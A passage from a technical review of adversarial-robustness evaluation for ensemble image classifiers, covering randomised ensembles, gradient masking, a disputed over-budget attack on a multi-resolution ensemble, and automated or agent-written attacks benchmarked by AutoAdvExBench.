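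Step 2 needs a gradient for every class, which is slow on data sets with many classes. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that searching only four candidate boundaries made ARC more than 14 times as fast on CIFAR-100 without making it less accurate.

### Boosted adversarial training

The main target was boosted adversarial training (BAT), which Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020. BAT trains one network with standard adversarial training, then trains a second only on the first network's adversarial examples, so the second is never trained against attacks aimed at itself. For each prediction, the ensemble picks one of the two networks at random. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, it picked the first with a probability of about 90%.

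They attacked BAT ensembles of five architectures on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The middle column comes from PGD on the exact average loss. (Their paper abbreviates this "adaptive PGD" as APGD, which is easy to confuse with Auto-PGD.)

| Network | Single adversarially trained network, PGD | BAT, average-loss PGD | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
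| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

On ResNet-20, an apparent gain of 15 points became a loss of five. The pattern was the same on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and under ℓ2 budgets. Making the average-loss attack more thorough did not make it stronger. With a random start and ten restarts, accuracy on the ResNet-20 ensemble rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. That is odd for a more thorough attack, but it makes sense if a higher average loss can mean a less effective perturbation.

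The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, because the single networks were tested with PGD rather than ARC. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's later work, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 41.99% under ARC. That network may have been trained differently, but its score suggests that the single networks in the table would also have scored lower under ARC, the stronger attack. Better evidence comes from a test that used ARC throughout and varied the probability of picking the first network. Robust accuracy was highest when that probability was 100%, meaning the second network was never used.

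A quick calculation would have raised the alarm before anyone wrote a new attack. The second network has no robustness of its own, so an attacker can fool it on any image. PGD fools the first ResNet-20 on 54.34% of images, and there the ensemble is right at most 10% of the time. On the other 45.66%, the attacker can go after the second network instead, which leaves at most 90%. Together that gives

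$$0.5434\times0.1+0.4566\times0.9\approx 46.5\%$$

as the highest expected accuracy the pair could possibly have, almost 15 points below the 61.10% that average-loss PGD reported. Anyone can run this check on a randomised ensemble by attacking each member alone and scoring the results on the whole.

*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) independently broke BAT with a simpler attack. It describes the original attack as averaging the two networks' logits, which doesn't match an ensemble that picks one network or the other. Averaging their probabilities instead lowered accuracy from 60.72% to 37.37%, compared with 45.08% for one adversarially trained network of the same design. Dbouk and Shanbhag say the original attack averaged the losses, not the logits. Both replications of the original attack left accuracy at about 61%, on different networks, so the disagreement doesn't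 affect the outcome. Averaging probabilities can fail, as the two-classifier example shows, but it worked against BAT.

ARC was also a much stronger attack than average-loss PGD on a randomised ensemble that Dbouk and Shanbhag built from three DVERGE networks, each chosen with equal probability. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others and none of those made against itself. At 8/255, average-loss PGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.36%, about the level of adversarial training, while ARC reduced it to 14.88%.

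### When picking at random can help

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag asked whether the idea was hopeless or BAT was just a bad example of it. For two members the answer is exact. Let η<sub>1</sub> and η<sub>2</sub> be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each member, and let *D* be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but no single perturbation fools both. Random selection beats the better member if and only if

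$$D>|\eta_1-\eta_2| .$$

When that holds, it is always best to pick each member half the time, which gives a failure rate of ½(η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> − *D*). If an attacker can fool each member on half the images and *D* is 10%, the failure rate falls from 50% to 45%.

BAT does badly on this test. Its two networks have failure rates of about 54% and 100%, so *D* would have to exceed 46%. This means that on most of the images where the first network is vulnerable, no adversarial example that fools it could also fool the second. Adversarial examples transfer between networks too well for that to happen. Under the same rule, a 90–10 split can't be the one best choice, although the BAT paper reported that it was.

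For more members, sorted from most to least robust, no choice of probabilities can bring the failure rate below the smallest value of η<sub>k</sub>/*k*. Five members that each fail on half the images could in theory get down to 10%. A randomised ensemble can never be less robust than its worst member, but an ensemble that averages logits can. For example, two members might each be right by a small margin on one half of the images and wrong by a large margin on the other half. If their errors fall on different halves, the average is wrong on every image, while picking a member at random is right half the time.

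Dbouk and Shanbhag then built a better defence, BARRE. It starts with an adversarially trained network and adds members one by one. Each new member starts from the previous one's weights and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole randomised ensemble, itself included, which is the part BAT left out. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all under ARC, was:

| Network | One network | Random choice among independently trained members | BARRE |
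|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

BARRE is more robust than a single network under this attack, and prediction takes no more compute. Between 70% and 91% of the gain comes from adversarially training several networks from different random starting points and picking among them. BARRE's special training adds the rest. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that the results are far from the theoretical limit. All the robust accuracies in the table come from one attack, so testing with a differently built one would be a useful check.

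Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that defences with the same aim end up with the same weaknesses, so switching among them at random may protect very little. They made adversarial examples on one diffusion purifier and tried them on other purifiers, including simple filters and JPEG compression. At ℓ∞ 4/255, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which probably helped the examples transfer, but Wang and colleagues note that transfer from weak purifiers to strong ones was still low.

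### Replacing a bad gradient

Random choice can also cover up a gradient problem inside the members. The usual way around such a problem is BPDA, the backward-pass approximation already described for voting ensembles. Suppose an image passes through a processing step *g* before reaching a classifier *h*. The chain rule gives the gradient as

$$\nabla_x\,h(g(x))=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z h(z)\big|_{z=g(x)},$$

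where *J<sub>g</sub>* holds the derivatives of *g*. If *g* has no useful derivatives, BPDA takes *J<sub>g</sub>* from a smooth function that behaves similarly. When *g* returns almost the same image it received, the simplest stand-in is the identity function. *J<sub>g</sub>* then disappears from the formula, and the attack uses the classifier's own gradient.

One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke this way used thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's jump between zero and one with a ramp in the backward pass. On a network without adversarial training, their attack reduced accuracy to zero at a perturbation size of 0.031, while the developers' own attack had left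 it at 50%.

The function that BPDA substitutes when computing gradients has to resemble the real step. Wang and colleagues note that the identity function is a poor substitute for diffusion purifiers, because they alter the image too much. If a defence is both random and hard to differentiate, the attack needs EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to approximate the gradients.

### The front end that hid everything

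Boytsov and colleagues came across an extreme case. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier with frozen weights. This front end has a skip connection, which carries the input around its layers and adds it back at the end. They trained the front end adversarially, with a tiny learning rate of around 10<sup>−6</sup> and for at most one pass through the data. Its output stayed almost identical to its input, and clean accuracy did not change.

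Gradient attacks nevertheless stopped working. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with no adversarial training of the classifier itself:

| Attack | Classifier alone | With front end | Random choice among three with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 0% | 88% | 89% |
| Square | 1% | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with BPDA | – | 0% | 3% |

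Every operation in the front end has a derivative, and skip connections normally help gradients propagate. Boytsov and colleagues checked for infinite or undefined gradients and found none, although the values were more extreme than usual. They don't offer a full explanation. A function can, at least mathematically, stay close to the identity while its slope varies widely. For example, *x* + 0.001 sin(5000*x*) never differs from *x* by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from −4 to 6, so the gradient often has the wrong sign.

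In the Square row, the attack broke the single network despite the gradient masking, because it needs only the model's scores. It mostly failed against the ensemble because it compares scores before and after each change, and the random choice means those scores may come from different members. The randomness therefore blocked the black-box check that would normally have revealed that the front ends were stopping gradient attacks by masking gradients.

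The most striking result came from classifiers that already had some adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. Boytsov and colleagues attacked them at 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For the ensemble they expanded AutoAttack's rand version, which has only gradient attacks, by adding Square:

| Attack | One network with front end | Random choice among three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
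| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifiers without front ends | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The last row shows a simple adaptive attack. It runs Auto-PGD directly on the classifiers behind the front end, then submits the resulting images to the full system. The front end barely changes the images, so the perturbations remain.

Boytsov and colleagues report the two ensemble figures as 90.8 ± 2.5% and 18.2 ± 3.6%, and label these 99% confidence intervals. The usual formula for a proportion measured on 500 images gives ±2.5 and ±3.4 points at 95% confidence, and ±3.3 and ±4.4 at 99%, so the printed margins are close to 95% intervals. This discrepancy matters little because the two results are more than 70 points apart. The intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images, not for the chance that a better attack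 exists.

Even without adversarially trained classifiers, the best of these ensembles kept about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the expanded AutoAttack, compared with 71.1% for the best RobustBench model in the comparison. Under BPDA, the ensemble's accuracy was close to zero. RobustBench would not have accepted a randomised ensemble, but for someone running AutoAttack privately, its warning message would have been the only sign of a problem.

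Was AutoAttack simply unable to handle random choices? To find out, Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles without front ends. Their first attempt, with three copies of one architecture, was too easy. Plain PGD broke it almost completely without averaging any gradients, because examples that fooled one copy fooled the others. They then combined a ResNet-152, a WideResNet-28-10 and a vision transformer, adversarially trained at three different budgets, and attacked them at 8/255:

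| Training budget | Members attacked separately with PGD, average | Ensemble, PGD | Ensemble, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Plain PGD now failed badly because each step followed the gradient of one randomly chosen member. AutoAttack, which averages over random draws, reduced accuracy to slightly below the members' average. Random choice alone therefore doesn't defeat AutoAttack, and the 90.8% is probably due to the front ends.

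AutoAttack's figures in this control may be a little too low, because it can count an image as misclassified when one randomly chosen member gets it wrong. The true expected accuracy can't be below the average of the members' true robust accuracies. But AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, so the members would probably have scored lower under it too, and that could explain the whole gap between AutoAttack's figures and the members' average under PGD. Averaging the results of all three members on each final image would distinguish the two explanations.

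## Checking the attack: the multi-resolution ensemble dispute

A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one only if the adversarial examples behind it are valid. An invalid attack, such as one that changes pixels more than the budget allows, can give a figure below the true robust accuracy. Tests for hidden gradients won't catch this, because an attack that exceeds the budget passes them easily. It beats single-step and black-box attacks, and would probably find a planted adversarial example too.

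This happened in November 2024 to a team attacking the multi-resolution ensemble. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences.

### How the defence works

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that takes most of its ensemble members from a single network. It makes four versions of a CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and scales it back to full size. The network receives all four versions at once, as a single image with 12 colour channels instead of three.

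The second part is an ensemble of predictions from the network's intermediate layers, each made by a small linear classifier on that layer's output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack on a network's final output hardly affects the early and middle layers. If the attack makes the network classify a picture of a dog as a car, a classifier on a middle layer still predicts "dog". Attacks on early layers also left the late ones mostly unaffected. Like low transfer between ensemble members in general, this is little evidence of robustness to an attack on all the layers at once.

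The members' predictions are combined with CrossMax, a rule inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It is meant to stop one very confident member from deciding the outcome. Suppose three members score the classes cat, dog and ship, and an attack has fooled the third:

| | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | After subtracting each member's top score | After subtracting each class's top score |
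|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Member 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Member 3 | 0, 14, 2 | −14, 0, −12 | −14, 0, −9 |

Averaged logits are 3, 6.7 and 1, so an ordinary ensemble answers "dog". CrossMax takes the median of each class in the last column, which gives 0, −1 and −2, and answers "cat". Raising the third member's dog score from 14 to 100 would make no difference. (For the layers of one network, where early layers are less accurate, the rule takes the third-highest score instead of the median.)

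The same example shows how the rule affects gradients. Cat is the top class for the two members that determine its final score, so the rule subtracts cat's score from itself, and the result is always 0 with a gradient of zero as long as this ranking holds. Dog's final score of −1 comes from the second member alone. A gradient attack on the gap between cat and dog therefore gets no information from the first member, whose dog score could rise by half a point without changing the output.

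When there are dozens of layers, the one that determines a class's score can change from one attack step to the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. These changes make adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients, but don't necessarily make them rarer.

### What made it credible

The strongest version without adversarial training combined three of these self-ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it had 90.2% clean accuracy and about 72% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, compared with 73.7% robust accuracy for the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was about 48%, compared with 42.7% for the leaderboard's best model. Both of the ensemble's robust accuracies were measured with the rand version of AutoAttack.

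The CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 128 images, so its 95% interval from sampling error alone is roughly 63% to 79%, too wide to support a place on the leaderboard. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran this attack only at the end, at its default settings, and did not tune their models against it. That keeps the comparison with the leaderboard fair, but it doesn't show how well the defence withstands an adaptive attack.

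They also looked for gradient masking. On a CIFAR-100 model with some adversarial training, they replaced the final step of CrossMax with a plain mean and attacked the modified model. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They took this as a sign that CrossMax was very probably not masking gradients, since masking should have made the drop larger. But they attacked each variant separately and did not test the images made against the mean version on the CrossMax version, a step that later caused most of the loss in robust accuracy.

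The most persuasive evidence was visual. Attacks on ordinary classifiers produce what looks like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey square and followed their model's gradient towards "apple" for 400 steps, the result looked like an apple. Attacks allowed to make large changes turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and a cloud into a snowy mountain. It is natural to infer from such gradients that the model has learned to recognise objects more as people do.

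### An attack that went 20 times over its budget

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack left the defence with 1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 4% on CIFAR-10. Fort could not reproduce this with separately written code that tracked the size of each perturbation. The explanation was in the attackers' private code repository, and Fort describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025).

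The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Within a round, the code correctly kept every pixel within 8/255 of the image that the round had received. But from the second round on, that image was already perturbed. If *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original and *x<sub>n</sub>* the result of round *n*, the code enforced

$$\|x_n-x_{n-1}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{which only guarantees}\qquad \|x_n-x_0\|_\infty\le n\,\varepsilon .$$

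When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255. Even a perfect classifier's accuracy would drop to chance at that size, by the grey-image argument.

The mistake was in the data one function passed to the next. The PGD function was correct, so a test of that function would have passed. A check at the end of each round would also have passed if it compared the new image with the one the code then held as the original.

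The first author confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

Similar mistakes also make defences look better than they are. Six months before the attack paper, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) described a bug in the evaluation code of a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. Carlini argued that the defence paper's own figures already contained all the evidence that something was wrong.

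### The corrected attack

The corrected paper appeared in February 2025 with a more cautious title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Zhang and colleagues admit the error in it and report each stage of a new attack that stays within 8/255. On CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 62% |
| PGD on the defence itself | 54% |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax, with the images transferred back | 33% |
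| The same with EOT | 28% |
| Further steps and a new loss | 11% |

On CIFAR-100 the final figure was about 14%, compared with 48% under AutoAttack.

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, which is suspicious because AutoAttack's gradient attacks are supposed to improve on PGD. Replacing CrossMax then removed 21 points, far more than averaging over the noise (EOT) did. That fits the worked example above, where the rule discards most of what the members compute. But the order of the stages matters, and EOT might have contributed more if it had come first. The last stage removed another 17 points, so an evaluator who stopped after fixing the two obvious problems would still have reported more than twice the final figure.

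The stages used 100 images, so the 95% interval is about 6% to 19% for a result of 11%, and about 8% to 22% for a result of 14%. The sample is small for ranking defences but large enough here, because sampling error can't explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

The first paper's conclusion mostly holds, although its accuracy figures were too low. The defence is much less robust than AutoAttack suggested. It is also much less robust than ordinary adversarial training, which gives even a single ResNet-18 nearly 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 14% rather than 1%. The near-zero figures came from an attack under a different threat model.

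### How far Fort's reply goes

Fort also argues that the attack targeted the wrong model, a demonstration version from a public notebook. A stronger version, which uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, kept more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under an adaptive attack that stayed within the budget.

This complaint is reasonable, because a claim about a defence's best version should be tested on that version. But the 20% is weak evidence. Fort calls it preliminary, and the note doesn't give the number of images or the attack settings. Like any attack result, it is an upper bound on robustness, and the defence's own designer wrote the attack. It also lies inside the sampling interval around the 14% that Zhang and colleagues found for the weaker model. If "more than 20%" means the low twenties, it is less than half of the 48% originally claimed. The two sides disagree about how much robustness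 is left, but neither set of numbers supports the AutoAttack result.

Fort's other point concerns the definition of an adversarial example, which assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what the picture shows. Fort found that some successful attacks on the stronger model did seem to change the content. At a lecture at EPFL in November 2024, the audience classified two attacked images using a short list of classes. Most took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had.

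If this were common, counting such images as failures would understate the model's robustness. It probably happens occasionally, because CIFAR images are tiny and often ambiguous. But Fort picked the two images, the list of classes was restricted, and the note reports no comparison with how people labelled the originals. To explain the whole gap between 48% and 14%, people would have to agree with the model on 34 of every 100 test images. A proper study would take a random sample of the successful attacks, mix them with the unaltered originals, and let people choose from every class. It should also include attacks on an adversarially trained network, to see whether the effect is specific to this defence.

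At least one later evaluation, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), included the defence. It tested whether AI agents could attack dozens of published defences by themselves. Only one agent has a result for this defence, and it lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. A careful attack by people had already lowered accuracy to 11%, so the agent's result is almost no evidence of how robust the defence is, and it would be a mistake to cite 83.7% as a robustness figure.

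### Do meaningful gradients show robustness?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model will be robust if adversarial attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The corrected attack is strong evidence against this hypothesis, at least as a test an evaluator could rely on. Zhang and colleagues say that meaningful gradients don't prove robustness and point to a parallel in ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

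A separate experiment in the original defence paper also gives reason to doubt the hypothesis. It used ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP, all undefended, to generate pictures. A plain attack on CLIP produced noise, but adding random noise and small shifts during the attack, and building the perturbation from several resolutions at once, produced a recognisable picture of Cambridge. CLIP hadn't become any more robust, so the picture's clarity must have come from the search method. The multi-resolution ensemble puts the same three ingredients inside the model, where every gradient passes through them, so attacks on it could look meaningful for that reason alone.

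More recent work suggests that the connection is real but loose. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until a network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. They repeated this many times for each class on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled. Images from more robust networks filled fewer dimensions, closer to the number for natural photographs. But none of the sample images shown for a network with 43% robust accuracy is recognisable. For a network with 71%, people could identify images from only a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer.

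A network can therefore be fairly robust without producing meaningful images, and the multi-resolution ensemble produced them even though it wasn't very robust. Salvatore and colleagues also left out models with masked gradients, because sampling from them would have taken too much computation. An evaluator would most like such a test for those models, but the correlation may not hold for them.

### Checking an attack before publishing it

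Since the error, Zhang and colleagues have saved the adversarial images to disk and checked them in a separate script. Any evaluator can do the same in an afternoon, but the check is useful only if a few details are right.

**The checking script should load the originals again from the data set**, because a script that imports the attack's variables would have compared each image with the wrong reference and found no violations. For every image, the script should compute the largest absolute difference from the original and confirm that it is at most ε, with a tolerance of around 10<sup>−6</sup> for rounding, and that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 budget, it should compute the Euclidean length of the difference instead. It should report the maximum over all images, since an average can hide a few large violations.

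The file format matters a little because saving as 8-bit images rounds each value to a multiple of 1/255, which can undo an attack that only just succeeded. Rounding can't push a change beyond 8/255, since the original values are already multiples of 1/255. Saving the exact floating-point values avoids the rounding, but if the threat model is someone uploading image files, the rounded versions are the ones to score.

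**The check should run the original model on the saved images**, using the complete defence in evaluation mode with its real combination rule, not the averaged-output copy that the attack may have used. A randomised defence needs fresh draws, preferably many per image, because AutoAttack can count an image as broken after one unlucky draw. This probably explains why Fort and Lakshminarayanan list their best CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training at 71.9% robust accuracy overall but at 68.8% in the columns for the individual attacks. For their ResNet-18, the two figures are 64.1% and 44.5%.

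*AutoAdvExBench* builds in this separation. An attacker submits 1,000 images made under a stated limit, and the benchmark measures the defence's accuracy on them, regardless of how the attacker made them.

Looking at some of the adversarial images is a useful addition to the numerical check. Fort reproduces an image from the faulty attack with a change of 83/255, and the damage is obvious. A page of twenty images beside their originals would have exposed the problem. Looking can't replace the numerical check, since few people could tell a change of 12/255 from one of 8/255 by eye, but it is the only way to notice images whose content has really changed.

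**Evaluators should send the code and the images to the defence's developers before publication.** The developers have the strongest motive to find a mistake, and in this dispute, one of them found the mistake within three weeks of the paper's appearance. They can also say whether the attack targets the right version of the model. Developers who want their strongest model tested need to release its weights, because otherwise the evaluator will have to use whatever is public.

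## How far adaptive attacks can be automated

People who had already broken many defences designed the attacks that broke ADP, EMPIR and the multi-resolution ensemble. Most developers have no such expert to call on, so software that could design an attack for each new ensemble would help them a lot. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Some of their strategies worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that an attack always needs careful tuning to its defence.

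That argument counts against a fixed suite like AutoAttack, but much less against a program that tries many attacks on each defence and keeps the ones that work. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built such a program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*.

### Searching over the parts of known attacks

Yao and colleagues noticed that hand-built adaptive attacks mostly reuse the same parts. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches over combinations of these parts. (It is a different program from the 2022 attack of almost the same name that sometimes matched MORA.)

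The tool chooses among eight attack algorithms, including PGD, APGD, FAB, Square and NES, and sets the number of steps, restarts and gradient samples. It also picks one of five loss formulas, which can aim at any wrong class or at a particular one. Finally, it can alter the network, either by removing a layer or by using BPDA to replace the layer's backward pass with the identity function or a small trained network. The altered network serves only to make the images, and the tool then tests them on the original. The search goes as follows:

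1. Run APGD with cross-entropy on each permitted alteration of the network, and keep the one that helps most.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, using the results so far to choose the next combination.
3. Retest the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then keep the winner.
4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

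Yao and colleagues ran the tool on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. For ten of them, it lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. For the other 14, the two were about equally strong. These are some of the results:

| Defence and ℓ∞ budget | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all network, 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| The same with adversarial training, 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
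| Network with a detector for adversarial examples, 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| Top RobustBench model in the test, 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| ADP ensemble, 4/255 | 4.14% | 3.94% |
| Feynman-Kac ResNet ensemble, 8/255 | 50.84% | 50.81% |

The accuracy in the second row depends heavily on the time limit. The search allowed each attack one second per image, which excluded the slower ones. With 30 seconds, it selected the score-based attack NES, and accuracy fell to 17.70%. The search and the attack together took about 64 hours on one graphics card. For the detector in the third row, allowing eight attacks instead of three lowered accuracy to 26.87%, below the 31.6% that its developers had reached with a hand-built attack and black-box attacks combined.

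The search tool sometimes did better than human attackers and sometimes slightly worse. On another defence with a detector, it left 3.07% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy to zero.

Part of its advantage came from ordinary tuning. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues compared four attacks at their libraries' default settings with the best configuration the search found for each. The tuned attacks lowered accuracy by a further 5.5 points on average, typically using steps about four times as large and at least 50% more of them. An evaluator who follows the convergence tests described earlier would get much of that gain without any search.

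### Building a better fixed suite

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated a smaller part of the job. Their method, AutoAE, picks attacks from a pool and decides how many steps each should get. If *Q*(*S*) is the share of images that a set of attacks *S* breaks, AutoAE repeatedly adds the attack *a* and number of steps *t* with the highest value of

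$$\frac{Q(S\cup\{(a,t)\})-Q(S)}{t}.$$

AutoAE repeatedly adds the attack from its pool that breaks the most new images per step. Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in 20 steps and attack B breaks 45 in 50. AutoAE adds A first because it breaks two images per step, while B breaks only 0.9. If B would then break ten of the remaining images in 50 steps and attack C would break nine in 30, AutoAE adds C next. It stops when no attack in the pool breaks another image or the next addition would exceed the limit on total steps.

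Each image counts only once, however many attacks break it, so an attack's contribution can only shrink as the set grows. Liu, Peng and Tang use this to prove that AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any selection from the pool could achieve in the same number of steps. The guarantee is loose, since if the best selection would break 90% of the images, AutoAE is guaranteed to break only 57%. It also applies only to the model and images used to build the set, and does not cover attacks outside the pool.

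AutoAE did much better than that in practice. Liu, Peng and Tang built one set of attacks on an adversarially trained model for ℓ∞ budgets and another for ℓ2, then ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The sets did at least as well as existing suites on 44 of the defences, and on 29 they gave a lower robust accuracy than any previously known.

But the sets are not adaptive attacks in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because they were the same for every defence. Liu, Peng and Tang recommend them as a minimal test for new defences, which seems right. They run every attack separately, whereas an earlier method, Composite Adversarial Attacks, starts each attack from the previous one's result and has to clip the accumulated change. Omitting that clipping would cause the same kind of error that put the first attack on the multi-resolution ensemble over its budget.

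### AI agents and real research code

A search like Yao and colleagues' can only combine parts that people have already put into it. In 2021 they wrote that finding truly new attacks was a creative process that could not yet be fully automated. A language model that can read a defence's code and write its own attack is not limited to a fixed list of parts. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests how well this works. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on the benchmark, had called automation impossible in 2020.

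The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences. Carlini and colleagues filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code, then tried to run each one. Most still did not work after a few hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 from a Google self-study course that rewrites published defences as simply as possible for students. An agent can be given the paper, the code, a working version of the model and 1,000 images. It breaks a defence if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

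Simply asking a model to write the attack failed every time, even with eight attempts per defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore split the job into four tasks: run the model, make it differentiable, carry out a single-step attack and extend that to many steps. The first two rows below come from the March 2025 version of the paper and the others from the version published that July:

| Agent | Teaching examples broken | Research code broken |
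|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

By mid-2025, agents could break more than a third of these published defences without an expert designing each attack. This contradicts the strongest form of the 2020 position, although experts had designed the four-task procedure that the agents followed.

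The gap between the two columns suggests that messy code was a large part of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations to run, made 22 differentiable, and completed a single-step attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures were therefore failures to run the code, before gradients mattered. None of the models in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated version of Google's machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 doesn't have. Even giving a model the published paper that had broken a defence did not significantly raise its success rate.

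A more worrying failure for anyone testing an ensemble is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix when a defence had misleading gradients. In one case it replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable step with the sum of the input pixels, which runs without errors but gives the attack no useful direction.

The 37% also somewhat understates how well the agents do, because some of the defences may be too robust for any attack to break under the benchmark's rule. One of these is the pre-trained network whose accuracy AutoAttack reduces to 54.92%. Its clean accuracy in the benchmark is 88.7%, so an agent would have to reduce its accuracy under attack to below 44.4%, and one that matched AutoAttack would fail. The best agent in the March version reduced it to 60.6%.

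There appear to be no published AutoAdvExBench results for models released in 2026. Programming caused many of the failures, and agents have become much better at long programming tasks since mid-2025, so current models would probably break considerably more than 37%. It is harder to guess how much they have improved at recognising and fixing masked gradients.

### What automation can do for an ensemble

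There is little evidence on ensembles. AutoAE's 29 improvements are across leaderboard models in general, many of which are adversarially trained single networks. Yao and colleagues tested two ensembles, and their search improved on AutoAttack by only 0.20 and 0.03 points.

The search gained little on ADP, but it may have missed stronger attacks. It left 3.94% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced a released ADP ensemble to zero accuracy at the smaller budget of 0.01. The two models differed, since Yao and colleagues' version seems to have included extra layers such as JPEG compression. But the search's eight algorithms did not include the Brendel-Bethge attack, which had broken the last images in the hand-built evaluation.

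AutoAdvExBench includes at least three ensembles, and no agent had broken any of them in the March 2025 version. Two have readily comparable results at about 8/255:

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Best AI agent, March 2025 | Best attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | Below 5% |
| Multi-resolution | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11% |

The third was EMPIR, which a simple PGD attack had already broken in 2020, so the agents' failure is very little evidence that it is hard to attack.

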